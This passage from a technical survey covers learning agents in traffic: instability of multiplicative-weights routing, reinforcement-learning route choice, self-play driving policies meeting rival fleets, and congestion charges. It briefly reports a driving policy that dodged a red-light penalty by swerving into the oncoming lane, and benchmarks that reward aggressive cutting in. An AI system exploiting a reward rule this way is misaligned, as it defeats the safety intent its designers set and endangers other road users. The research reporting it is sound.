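The drivers learn by *multiplicative weights*. Each day, every driver multiplies the probability of taking each route by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that route's cost, then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. The learning rate ε sets how strongly drivers react. If today's share on the first route is *x*, tomorrow's is

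$$x' = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}}, \qquad a = N\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

For small ε, *a* is roughly the traffic times the learning rate.

The rule is easier to follow if we write it in terms of the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{x'}{1-x'} = \ln\frac{x}{1-x} - a(x-b).$$

Suppose the share is slightly off equilibrium, at *b* + δ. Near *b*, a change of δ in the share changes the log-odds by δ/(*b*(1 − *b*)), so the next day's error is approximately

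$$\delta' = \big[1 - a\,b(1-b)\big]\,\delta.$$

The error shrinks only if the bracket lies between −1 and 1, which requires *ab*(1 − *b*) < 2. When this product is below 1, the share approaches equilibrium from one side. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots, but by less each day. Above 2, each correction near the equilibrium leaves a larger error than before.

For two identical routes, *b* is 1/2 and the limit is *a* = 8. If *a* is 10 and 60% of drivers start on the first route, its share on the following days is 36%, 70%, 24%, 81%, 16% and 85%, and it ends up alternating between about 86% and 14%. Each day, most drivers switch to the route that was nearly empty the day before and fill it.

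Chotibut and colleagues show that the average cost, as a multiple of the optimum, is

$$1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{b(1-b)}.$$

Here the share is always about 0.355 away from 1/2, so the variance is 0.126 and the cost is about 1.5 times the optimum. A driver who stayed on either route would have an average cost one third lower. Regret therefore never vanishes, so the guarantee in the previous subsection does not apply. At *a* = 20, more than 99% of the drivers switch together every day and the cost is 1.97 times the optimum. This ratio cannot exceed 2, because the variance of a share with mean *b* is at most *b*(1 − *b*).

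If the routes differ so that *b* = 0.7, the equilibrium becomes unstable at *a* ≈ 9.5. As *a* rises further, the share first alternates between two values, then cycles through four, and eventually behaves chaotically. Chaos here means that infinitely many starting points have paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. Chotibut and colleagues prove that chaos occurs for every *b* other than 1/2 once *a* is large enough, and extend their results to more than two routes, polynomial costs and atomic games with many agents.

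The model assumes that all drivers see the cost of both routes and update on the same day. Human drivers are less synchronised than that, but a fleet whose cars all download the same update overnight would come closer.

### Peaks that the averages hide

Traffic counts averaged over many days would not show any of this. Under the log-odds formula, the sum of *a*(*x* − *b*) over all days equals the difference between the first and last log-odds. Chotibut and colleagues show that the share stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, so this difference is bounded, and it approaches zero when divided by the number of days. The average share therefore converges to exactly the equilibrium share *b*, even when the path is chaotic.

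Average density understates danger whenever risk is convex in density, because a crowded day adds more harm than a quiet one avoids. The table applies three of the risk curves from the second section to two identical routes. Each entry is the average harm divided by the harm at a steady even split.

| Type of harm | Alternating between 86% and 14% | Nearly everyone on one route |
| --- | --- | --- |
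| Two-vehicle crashes | 1.5 | 2 |
| Three-vehicle crashes | 2.5 | 4 |
| Aircraft conflicts, including those that avoidance causes | 5.1 | No limit |

The last row assumes that an even split fills each route to half of its maximum density. Each route then reaches 86% of its maximum every other day, and at that density avoidance manoeuvres set off long chains of further conflicts. An inspector who looked only at average density would miss these peaks and conclude that both routes were half full.

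Vanishing regret would not rule out such peaks either. Blum and colleagues also consider agents who choose among *n* identical links, with social cost defined as the load on the busiest link. The price of anarchy then grows roughly as log *n*/log log *n*, but the price of total anarchy grows at least as fast as √*n*.

Suppose 100 drones share 100 corridors. In every round, ten drones crowd into one corridor and the other 90 have a corridor each, with the assignments rotating so that every drone uses every position equally often. If the cost of using a corridor equals the number of drones in it, a drone's cost is 10 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, or 1.9 on average. Always using the same corridor would have raised that average to 1.99, so no drone has regret. The total cost is 1.9 times the optimum, which is within the bound of 2.5. Yet every round puts ten drones in one corridor, creating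 45 pairs that could collide, although there would be none if each drone had its own corridor.

### Smaller steps and growing traffic

One remedy is for drivers to learn more slowly. Since *a* is roughly traffic times learning rate, a tenth of the learning rate allows ten times the traffic. Two identical routes become unstable at about 800 units of traffic if the learning rate ε is 1%, and at about 8,000 if it is 0.1%. But at any fixed learning rate, enough traffic makes the equilibrium unstable. Drivers with a very low learning rate will also barely react to a closed bridge.

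Learning rates can also shrink over time, for instance in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over *T* days. Regret then vanishes, but perhaps too slowly to matter. A standard bound on average regret with two routes is $2\sqrt{\ln 2/T}$ times the worst possible cost, and Chotibut and colleagues point out that the worst possible cost in a city is the traffic jam that would result if everyone took the same road. If that jam lasted 100 hours, the bound would guarantee an average regret below half an hour only after about 110,000 days, or 300 years. This worst-case figure holds however the other drivers behave, and actual learning could be much faster. However, Chotibut and colleagues also cite simulations of 20 mobile devices choosing among three wireless networks, in which multiplicative weights failed to settle and did worse than naive greedy choices.

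If traffic grows as the learning rate shrinks, the system can remain unstable forever. With a learning rate of $1/\sqrt n$ on day *n*, traffic growth proportional to $\sqrt n$ is enough. Traffic would then increase tenfold in the 27 years between day 100 and day 10,000. Few cities could fit that many cars on their roads, so this result seems more relevant to a new drone network than to commuter traffic.

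Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) prove that in nonatomic routing, drivers whose regret vanishes do approach an approximate equilibrium. The rate depends on their regret and on the steepest slope of any delay function. Delay rises steeply on roads near capacity, so the guarantee is weakest there.

A different algorithm may also help. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) shows that if a smoothness argument with bounded constants proves that equilibria are fully efficient, then a family of no-regret algorithms can approach a Nash equilibrium. Such a proof exists for the two routes above. Their costs are proportional to load, and since $xy \le \tfrac12x^2 + \tfrac12y^2$, the smoothness inequality holds with λ = μ = 1/2, which gives a ratio of 1. The instability is therefore probably due more to the learning rule than to the network. No such proof is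 possible for Pigou's roads, because their price of anarchy is 4/3.

### Selfish learners in simulated traffic

Several recent experiments put learning cars into traffic simulators and measure travel time, but none of them counts crashes. Two of these studies use the simulator described in *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), in which automated cars accelerate, brake and accept gaps exactly as the human drivers do. The automated cars differ only in their choice of route, which each car makes once a day.

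*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of 22 drivers with two routes to the same destination. Drivers on the shorter route have to give way where the two meet. This game has two equilibria. If all drivers take the shorter route, nobody has to give way and the average trip takes 53.1 seconds, which is the optimum. If all take the longer route, the average trip takes 65.9 seconds, but no driver gains by switching alone, because that driver would have to wait for the others. The average trip is therefore 1.24 times as long in the worse equilibrium as in the better one.

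The human drivers first learned for 200 simulated days and settled on the shorter route. When the researchers then replaced one driver with a learning car, every algorithm quickly found the same route. When ten cars learned at once, five of the seven algorithms had not converged after 8,000 days (nearly 22 years). With these five, average trip times ranged from 67.0 to 71.8 seconds, longer than in either equilibrium, so the ratio of 1.24 did not limit the loss. The other two algorithms took thousands of days to converge. These problems began with as few as three to five learning cars.

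One reason is that the learners keep changing each other's circumstances. Some of the algorithms use *independent learning*, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. That works if the environment stays the same, but here it includes nine other cars that are also experimenting. Algorithms that share information during training have an advantage in principle, but three of the four in this test failed.

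Trips can take longer when human drivers also adapt. With the two successful algorithms, the average trip took 54.0 and 57.4 seconds when the humans kept to their route. When the humans could also change routes, traffic drifted from the better equilibrium towards the worse one. The averages rose to 72.3 and 70.1 seconds, and the human drivers lost more time than the automated cars.

Psarou and colleagues argue that training in simulation first would not fully spare real traffic from this, because current simulators do not reproduce human route choice well enough and part of the training would have to take place on actual roads. Their network is tiny, however, and larger ones do not always give such bad results. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör and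 replaced a third of them with learning cars. These cut their travel times by up to 5%, and they were faster than the human drivers whenever their reward included their own travel time. The human drivers' times rose or fell depending on what else the reward included.

These failures may also affect safety, although nobody has measured this. In the two-route network, every car that takes the longer route makes cars on the shorter one give way. Splitting between the routes therefore creates crossing conflicts that do not exist when every car takes the same route, and the simulator records only the resulting delay.

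### A reward for causing less delay

A follow-up study tested whether learning improves if each car also takes into account the delay it causes. In Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, car *j* minimises

$$e_j + \beta \sum_{i \ne j} \tanh\big(e_i - e_i^{(-j)}\big).$$

Here $e_i$ is the travel time of driver *i*, and $e_i^{(-j)}$ is what it would have been without car *j*. To find the second number, the researchers remove the car and run the same day again with all other choices unchanged. The difference is a measured version of the term $x\,\ell'(x)$ that selfish drivers on Pigou's roads ignore. (This β is a weight and has nothing to do with the slope β above.)

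The study again used 22 drivers, two routes and ten learning cars, but the remaining human drivers always took the shorter route. Selfish learners then have only one equilibrium, which is also the optimum. The researchers confirmed this by checking all 1,024 combinations of choices. The price of anarchy is 1, so any loss must come from the learning. The table gives average travel times in seconds after training. The social reward counts delay to all drivers.

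| Algorithm | Selfish reward: automated cars | Selfish reward: humans | Social reward: automated cars | Social reward: humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCB | 65.7 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 | 70.3 | 59.2 | 51.7 |

UCB picks routes that have done well or that the car has rarely tried. MAPPO is a version of PPO that uses shared information during training, and IDQN is a form of independent learning. With all three, the social reward shortened trips for the automated cars and saved human drivers 13 to 19 seconds. Results were about as good when the reward counted only delay to other automated cars, and when the simulated traffic varied randomly from day to day.

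With the social reward, the cars could come close to the best combination of routes after as little as 100 days of training. The equilibrium was the same for every positive weight the researchers checked, so the reward helped the cars find an equilibrium that already existed. It probably helped because a car on the longer route immediately lost reward for delaying the others, and did not have to infer the better route from its own erratic travel times. The proof that the equilibrium does not move assumes that whatever is faster for a car is also better for the others. This assumption is false on Pigou's roads, where the same reward would move the equilibrium towards the optimum.

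The formula uses tanh, which levels off at 1, so it does not weigh delays in proportion to their length. A delay of 1.2 seconds to another driver counts as 0.83, while delays of 9.6 and 21 seconds both count as 1. With the weight of 200 used in these runs, delaying one driver by a few seconds reduces a car's reward about as much as adding 200 seconds to its own travel time. The levelling off may make training more stable, but it would suit a reward for avoiding crashes poorly, since a fatal collision would count about the same as a scratch.

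Psarou and colleagues also tried a model of the town of Saint-Arnoult, where the equilibrium and the optimum differ. It had 111 travellers, ten of them in learning cars that each chose among three routes. After 300 days of training, with a weight of 0.3, six of the ten cars had shorter trips under the social reward than under the selfish one, and the ten together saved 0.4%. The total for all travellers fell by about 0.02%, from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, which is less than the variation between repeated runs with selfish cars. When the reward counted only delay to other automated cars, the total rose by about a second. The larger test gives little evidence of a benefit to traffic as a whole, though ten cars out of 111 could not have changed the total much in so short a time.

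The reward also takes a lot of computation. Each new combination of routes requires one extra simulation per learning car, so covering all 1,024 combinations in the small network takes 10,240 extra runs. On a real road, nobody can repeat a day with one car missing, so a developer would have to estimate that car's effect from a model. Its effect on crash risk is even harder to estimate. If one trip in a million ends in a crash, a few thousand simulated days with 22 drivers will probably contain no crashes, with or without the car. Researchers would need far more runs or a more frequent substitute for crashes, such as hard braking.

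### When some agents learn faster than others

The agents in these experiments all learned the same way, but companies will retrain their cars at different intervals and with different amounts of data. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) studies simulated commuters who learn at different speeds. It defines the *price of learning* at a given moment as the expected social cost of the agents' current policies divided by the optimum. This ratio equals the price of anarchy at the worst equilibrium, but it can be higher while the agents are still learning. For the drivers who alternate between 86% and 14%, it is 1.5 every day.

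The first test used a version of Braess's network with two starting points and 100 commuters at each. The equilibrium is optimal before the shortcut opens, and the price of anarchy is 4/3 afterwards. When both groups learned at the same rate, total travel time settled between the optimum and the equilibrium, and neither group had a lasting advantage. When one group learned faster, it had shorter trips throughout training and at the end. The total was about the same in both cases, so the faster group gained at the other's expense with little change in the price of learning.

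The second test modelled passengers on the Amsterdam metro, where crowding makes trips longer. The price of anarchy is 1 for the network before the North–South line opened in 2018, after it opened, and with a hypothetical further line. In the first two networks, total cost eventually reached the optimum, but it stayed well above the optimum for thousands of rounds when one group learned five times as fast as the other. With the hypothetical line, some combinations of learning rates kept total cost above the optimum permanently. In several cases, the slower learners also had longer trips than at equilibrium.

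Michailidis and colleagues suggest helping slower groups by providing real-time travel information or opening new lines in phases. A comparable measure for vehicles might limit how many cars an operator can update at once, which would also make it harder for a whole fleet to switch routes overnight.

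## Vehicles trained apart that meet on the same road

We test whether a set of driving policies is a Nash equilibrium by changing one vehicle's policy at a time and keeping the others fixed. The price of anarchy bounds in the earlier sections rely on this test or on its average over many days.

A policy that passes this test in training can still fail it on the road, because the other vehicles there behave differently. A developer may train a car against recorded traffic, which never reacts to it, or with copies of itself, so that it later meets a rival's cars that learned another convention. Even a car trained against its rivals' current software will face different behavior once they retrain. It may also gain by pushing in now if the rivals will learn to yield when they retrain.

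### A crossing where both ratios are 1

Suppose two cars reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment, and each can go or yield. Each cell gives car A's cost, then car B's, in invented units.

| | B goes | B yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goes | 100 and 100 (total 200) | 0 and 1 (total 1) |
| A yields | 1 and 0 (total 1) | 2 and 2 (total 4) |

There are two pure equilibria, in each of which one car goes and the other yields. Both have a total cost of 1, the lowest possible, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1 if neither car randomises. There is also a randomised equilibrium, in which each car goes with a probability *q* that makes going and yielding equally costly for the other. Going costs 100*q* on average and yielding costs *q* + 2(1 − *q*), so *q* = 2/101, or about 2%. The expected total cost is then about 4, and the cars crash about once in 2,550 meetings.

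Now suppose the cars belong to two companies that trained them separately. A car that trains with copies of itself can't learn to go every time, because its copy would go too. It has to learn a cue, such as letting the car on the left go first. The other company's cars could just as easily learn to let the car on the right go first. If both companies happen to settle on the same cue, a meeting costs 1. If they don't, both cars go in half of the meetings and both yield in the other half, for an average of (200 + 4)/2 = 102. If each company's cue is a matter of chance, the expected cost is

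$$\tfrac12\,(1 + 102) = 51.5.$$

The answer is the same if each fleet simply learns "go" or "yield" at random, because the four cells are then equally likely.

This is about 13 times the cost of the worst equilibrium, and one meeting in four ends in a crash. Like the mismatched merge policies in the first section, this outcome is not an equilibrium, so the equilibrium bounds don't cover it. The bounds for agents with vanishing regret don't cover it either, because a car that goes half of the time against a rival doing the same has an average cost of 25.75, and always yielding would reduce that to 1.5.

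Zanardi and colleagues suggest that a satisfactory bound would make global coordination unnecessary, since selfish vehicles would do well enough without it. At this crossing, the bound for pure equilibria is the best possible, yet coordination is still the only difficulty. The paper also says that the hard part of a driving interaction is arguably agreeing on who goes first. A price of anarchy bound applies only after the drivers have agreed on this.

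### Training against recordings

*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games Under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2021) points out that developers of motion planners have traditionally treated driving as a problem for one vehicle, sometimes with recorded human trajectories as the surrounding traffic. A recording holds the other vehicles fixed, as the equilibrium test requires, but it tests only one car. If the recorded driver at a crossing yielded, the car's best response is to go. But that driver yielded to someone else and might not have yielded to this car. Two cars that learned from such recordings will both go when they meet at a crossing.

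*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a simulator that starts from nine-second scenes recorded by Waymo cars. A policy gains 1 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road. Policies trained against replayed human traffic had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2–0.3% in that traffic, and a collision rate of 0.8–1.2% when copies of the same policy drove every vehicle. Some of the increase may come from a difference in counting, since the paper's main table includes all collisions among copies but reports at-fault collisions separately for replayed traffic.

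The usual remedy is *self-play*, in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles and learn together. But training a single vehicle in traffic that reacts to it may be enough. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy that trained as the only learner in mixed simulated traffic with one that also controlled up to ten of the other vehicles. The two did about equally well over six tests, even though the self-play version trained for twice as many updates.

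### Partners from outside the training

Self-play removes the mismatch only when cars meet copies of themselves. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by self-play for 100 billion steps, then put one car running it among other kinds of traffic. They used 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings, chosen for dense interaction such as merges, blocked lanes and unprotected turns.

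| Surrounding traffic | At-fault collisions | Reached the destination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of the same policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| A separately trained policy, aggressive setting | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| The same separate policy, normal setting | 3.4% | 88.8% |
| Rule-based cars that react to the car ahead | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| Cars that imitate human drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| The separate policy, cautious setting | 5.9% | 76.0% |
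| Recorded traffic that does not react | 21.2% | 63.7% |

The figure for recorded traffic probably exaggerates the danger, because a recorded car keeps to its path even when another car is in the way. But even among rule-based cars, the policy's collision rate is eight times as high as among copies of itself. The policy also collides far more often with unfamiliar cars that drive cautiously than with aggressive ones. It drives assertively, so it probably never learned how to handle cars that hesitate. If so, the mismatch in driving style matters more than how aggressive the other cars are.

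At every stage of training, the policy collided about ten times as often among rule-based cars as among copies of itself. A reward that also covered comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap.

The self-play policies of Cornelisse and colleagues improved greatly with more varied training scenes. On 200 especially interactive scenes, the policies' at-fault rate against replay fell from 46.2% after training on ten scenes to 4.1% after training on 10,000. Training on 50,000 brought no further improvement.

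Thirty minutes of human driving data also helped. The researchers first trained a policy to imitate the data, then ran self-play with a penalty for straying from that policy. Over 10,000 ordinary scenes, this cut the at-fault collision rate against replay from 2.1% to 0.7%. The remaining crashes were also milder. Without human data, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, compared with 2.0% for a policy with it. On the 200 interactive scenes, the best policies with human data still caused a collision in 2.1–2.8% of runs.

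At the crossing, two companies that both imitate local drivers will probably end up with the same convention without talking to each other, because the human data would act as a shared cue. There is some evidence for this. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) trained policies separately from five random starting points and found that they did about as well with one another as with their own copies. But all five used the same method and the same kind of human data, which rival companies may not. No published test seems to pair the policies of two actual companies.

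A careful developer also can't fully protect its cars from a careless one. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) gave each simulated vehicle a random weight between 0 and 1 on avoiding collisions. Vehicles with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although fewer than a fifth of all pairs of vehicles would include one. The other vehicle's weight made little difference.

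### When pushing in pays

Suppose that at the crossing A's fleet has learned to yield and B's to go, so A loses 1 per meeting. If A's fleet starts to go as well, both sides lose 100 per meeting. By the equilibrium test, which assumes B's cars stay the same, the change is much worse for A. But B's developer will probably respond to its own losses by retraining the cars to yield. If that takes *n* meetings, A loses 100*n* and nothing afterwards. It would have lost as much by yielding for 100*n* meetings, so A is ahead from then on. With *n* = 10 that is 1,000 meetings, which a large fleet could reach quickly. If pushing in means creeping forward at walking pace, so that each side loses 5 in a standoff instead of 100, A is ahead after only 5*n* meetings.

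The total loss is 1 per meeting both before and after the fight, so the fight only moves a small loss from A to B. If each developer waits for the other to give in, the fight doesn't end.

Developers may end up building vehicles that push in without planning to, because some benchmarks reward it. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-play policy with an adjustable driving style on the interactive scenes of Distelzweig and colleagues. The policy's main failure was waiting too long; it ran out of time in 23.1% of cases and caused a collision in 3.8%. Changing its style from normal to aggressive raised its score from 58.5 to 69.9 out of 100, while at-fault collisions rose from 3.75% to 4.38%.

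The surrounding cars never learned, so only the tested car changed its behavior, as in the equilibrium test, and the change raised its benchmark score. The scoring favors pushing in because a task scores zero whether the car causes a crash or fails to arrive in time. Crashes that are not the tested car's fault do not lower the score if it still arrives.

A policy can also be assertive more selectively. Wei and colleagues' method returns to an earlier moment in a failed drive and tries other driving styles from there. It keeps a successful attempt only if no other vehicle newly crashes or leaves the road, or does so sooner than in the original drive. The policy then learns from the attempts that were kept. In its normal setting, the resulting policy scored 66.6 with at-fault collisions in 2.57% of cases, so it gained most of the benefit of aggression with fewer at-fault collisions than the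 original policy. Wei and colleagues did not measure how other vehicles fared around the finished policy.

### Rules that choose the equilibrium

Cars may not have to discover a convention, because traffic law supplies one. If every car at the crossing gives way to the car on its right, each meeting costs 1, regardless of who trained the cars. No car gains by breaking the rule while the others follow it, so the rule is largely self-enforcing.

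Human drivers seem to come close to playing a Nash equilibrium. Sarkar and Czarnecki compared 25 models of driver behaviour with 43,765 decisions by 3,913 road users at a busy intersection with traffic lights. They focused on left turns across traffic and right turns on red, where drivers have to judge for themselves when to go. The model that fit best was a pure Nash equilibrium with occasional errors, where the worse an error would be for the driver, the rarer it is.

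The cars have to follow the rule very reliably, though. Suppose each car misjudges who has priority in 1% of meetings, independently of the other. If one car is wrong, both go or both yield, and if both are wrong, they still pass without trouble. The expected cost is

$$0.99^2 + 0.01^2 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \times (200 + 4) \approx 3.0,$$

three times what it is when neither car makes mistakes.

Self-play alone does not teach traffic law. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 conflicts between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, with both cars running the same policy. The cars never collided, but the main-road car yielded in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, only one case changed. The cars shared a working convention unrelated to the law, and an unfamiliar vehicle that followed the law could not have relied on it.

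This policy had no reward for obeying stop lines. A developer could add one, but the researchers say they have yet to find a general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle yielded. A simpler rule can fail, as their penalty for running red lights sometimes did. The penalty applied when a vehicle crossed a stop line that covered only the incoming lane, and the policy sometimes avoided it by driving around the line in the oncoming lane.

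Formal responsibility rules try to make duties precise enough to program. The best known are those of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. One of them defines the minimum safe distance behind another car as

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car may accelerate at rate *a* during its response time ρ and then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. A car that keeps this distance won't hit the car ahead as long as these limits hold, so in this respect its safety doesn't depend on which equilibrium the other driver has in mind.

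### Merges and other places with weak rules

The formula can settle whether a merge was safe only if both developers use the same numbers. For two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s² and $b_f$ = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 30 metres if $b_r$ is 6 m/s² and 58 metres if $b_r$ is 4 m/s². A ramp car that enters 45 metres ahead of a freeway car has therefore merged properly by the first standard but cut in dangerously by the second. In heavy traffic, a ramp car that required 58 metres behind it would rarely be able to merge, because at 1,800 cars an hour and 90 km/h, cars are on average only 50 metres apart.

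Even a clear rule may lead to the wrong equilibrium. In many places the law requires a car on a ramp to give way. In the two-car merge from the first section, this leads to the worse pure equilibrium, with a total of 4 instead of 2. The better one depends on freeway cars easing off as a courtesy. The rule of giving way to the right also fails when four cars reach a crossing from four directions at once, because each has a car on its right and must wait.

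Signals could fill some of these gaps. A turn signal shows which way a driver wants to go but not who will give way, and two cars could both signal that they are going. Suppose each car sends a 0 or a 1 at the same moment, and the northbound car goes first if the digits match and second if they differ. As long as one car picks its digit at random, the other can't improve its chances through its choice of digit. Once the digits are sent, neither car gains by ignoring the result. This is a correlated equilibrium without a coordinator, but it requires rival companies to agree on a protocol.

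Weak rules may matter less at low speed. In the parking-lot simulations of *CoPark* (2026), a policy trained by self-play collided in 3.6% of runs among copies of itself, 4.1% among reactive rule-based cars and 6.0% among recorded cars. The difference between the first two rates is within the variation between training runs. The policy parked less often among its copies than among rule-based cars (80.4% against 84.7%) because the copies competed for space in the aisles.

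### Rival fleets in Austin

Driverless fleets from different companies now share city streets. In October 2026, Austin was the only city in the world where three companies ran driverless taxi services at the same time, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026). Waymo had carried paying passengers there since March 2025 and had about 250 cars. Amazon's Zoox started in March 2026, and Tesla opened its Cybercab service to the public on September 4. Cars from different companies cannot communicate with each other.

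That month somebody filmed three cars, one from each company, blocking one another on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The Waymo car kept inching forward and the Cybercab tried to reverse out of its way, but after several attempts they were still stuck. Priority rules help little on such a street because the obstruction is on both sides. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls it the first three-way standoff on film and mentions earlier standoffs between two cars. In early November a Waymo car in Austin turned into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymo cars (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*).

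These are press and blog accounts of single incidents, so they don't show how often rival cars get stuck. No public report seems to describe a crash between driverless cars of rival companies. In the nearest case, on November 16 in Phoenix, a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo car and pushed it into another stopped Waymo car from the same fleet, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Three people went to hospital.

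The known failures between rival fleets look more like both cars yielding than both cars going, as one would expect of cars that brake whenever a conflict looks likely. Suppose that when both cars at the crossing go, emergency braking prevents 99 crashes out of 100, and that each prevented crash costs each car 5. Both going then costs each car 5.95 on average, and the average cost per meeting for two fleets with random conventions falls from 51.5 to about 4.5.

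Better brakes also make it less risky to push in. At the randomised equilibrium, each car goes 29% of the time instead of 2%. The expected total falls from about 4.0 to 3.4, but the cars crash once in about 1,200 meetings instead of once in 2,550. Real fleets may never reach that equilibrium, but a developer whose rivals brake reliably has the same reason to make its own cars more assertive.

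## Making each vehicle pay for the risk it causes

A developer whose rivals brake reliably can make its own cars more assertive and leave the rivals with much of the cost. A charge equal to the cost the rivals bear would remove the advantage. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who also described the two roads.

### The marginal-cost charge

On Pigou's roads, each additional driver adds a total delay of $x\,\ell'(x)$ for the other drivers. Similarly, if each of *x* vehicles on a road has an expected crash cost of *r*(*x*), an additional vehicle raises the others' total expected crash cost by $x\,r'(x)$. The *marginal-cost charge* makes each vehicle pay this amount. If extra traffic makes the road safer, the charge is negative and each vehicle receives a subsidy.

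In the earlier example of two roads, the safe road takes an hour, and the fast road takes 1 − *b* hours and has a crash cost of *bx*. The charge on the fast road is therefore another *bx*. Drivers are indifferent between the roads when 1 − *b* + 2*bx* = 1, so half of them take each road, which is the optimum. If the authority charges only a fraction θ of the right amount, the share on the fast road is 1/(1 + θ). The table uses *b* = 0.01 and 1,000 cars.

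| Charge, relative to the right level | Cars on the fast road | Crash cost (hours) | Total cost (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Half | 667 | 4.4 | 997.8 |
| Full | 500 | 2.5 | 997.5 |
| Double | 333 | 1.1 | 997.8 |

A charge set at half the right level achieves eight-ninths of the possible reduction in total cost, but the crash cost is still 1.8 times its optimal level. Doubling the right charge gives the same total cost with far fewer crashes, so an authority that suspects it has undervalued crashes should probably err towards a higher charge.

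The totals exclude the payments because these only transfer money from drivers to the authority. With the full charge, each driver's cost, including the payment, is still exactly one hour. The authority collects the whole gain as revenue worth 2.5 hours, so drivers benefit only if it spends that revenue on them.

The charge produces the optimum only if drivers settle at an equilibrium, and it can make them less likely to settle. Where costs are proportional to traffic, the charge doubles them, which has the same effect on drivers who learn by multiplicative weights as doubling the traffic. Two identical routes that became unstable at about 800 units of traffic would become unstable at about 400. A fixed charge of *b*/2 on the fast road also produces the optimum and does not make costs rise faster with traffic, but the authority has to know the optimal split in advance.

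The charge may also leave more than one equilibrium. *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan, 2021) studies a public good, such as a road, whose use harms everyone in the population. If each additional user does more harm than the last, the charge leaves only one equilibrium, which is optimal. Otherwise, the worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad.

Suppose the first half of a town's residents to drive each add 10 units of harm, spread over the whole town, and the other half add 1 each because traffic is already very slow. Driving is worth 2 units to each resident, and each driver pays a charge equal to the marginal harm at the current level of traffic. If nobody drives, the charge is 10 and nobody starts. If everybody drives, the charge is 1 and everybody continues, even though the average harm per driver is 5.5 and each resident would lose only 2 by giving up driving.

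A fixed charge can do better. If the harm per additional user varies by at most a factor of *H*, Babaioff and colleagues show that a fixed charge at the geometric mean of the highest and lowest values of that harm keeps the ratio to at most √*H*. No charge that depends only on traffic can guarantee a lower ratio. In the town, this charge is about 3.2, and at that level nobody drives.

Learning agents may respond to information as well as to money. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, simulated agents that used Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, on Braess's network. A recommender steered the agents to the social optimum, which is not an equilibrium on that network, by choosing the signal each agent saw before picking a route. The method depends on agents whose behavior has not settled, and the researchers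 expect it to fail with agents whose regret vanishes.

They also note that road pricing has worked mainly by reducing driving, not by moving drivers to better routes. That is less of a drawback when the goal is to prevent crashes, because encounters between vehicles grow with the square of the traffic.

### Charges that help the worst equilibrium or the best one

With few agents, the marginal-cost charge on a resource with *x* users is (*x* − 1)[*c*(*x*) − *c*(*x* − 1)]. Including the charge, each user pays

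$$x\,c(x) - (x-1)\,c(x-1),$$

which is exactly what its presence adds to the social cost. A switch then changes the agent's own cost and the social cost by the same amount. The optimum is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1.

The same property can make a bad equilibrium more stable. In the three-agent game with costs equal to load, each agent on a long route had a cost of 5 and would also have had a cost of 5 after switching alone. With the charge, an agent's cost is 7 if it stays and 8 if it switches alone, because the first switch would raise the total cost, excluding charges, from 15 to 16. Each agent now has a reason to stay, even though that total would fall to 6 if all three switched.

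*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) found that the marginal-cost charge raises the worst-case price of anarchy for linear costs from 2.5 to 3. It also calculated which charges minimise the price of anarchy, among those based only on each resource's own cost function. *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2023) then worked out how these charges affect the best equilibrium.

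| Charge | Price of anarchy, linear | Price of stability, linear | Price of anarchy, quadratic | Price of stability, quadratic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
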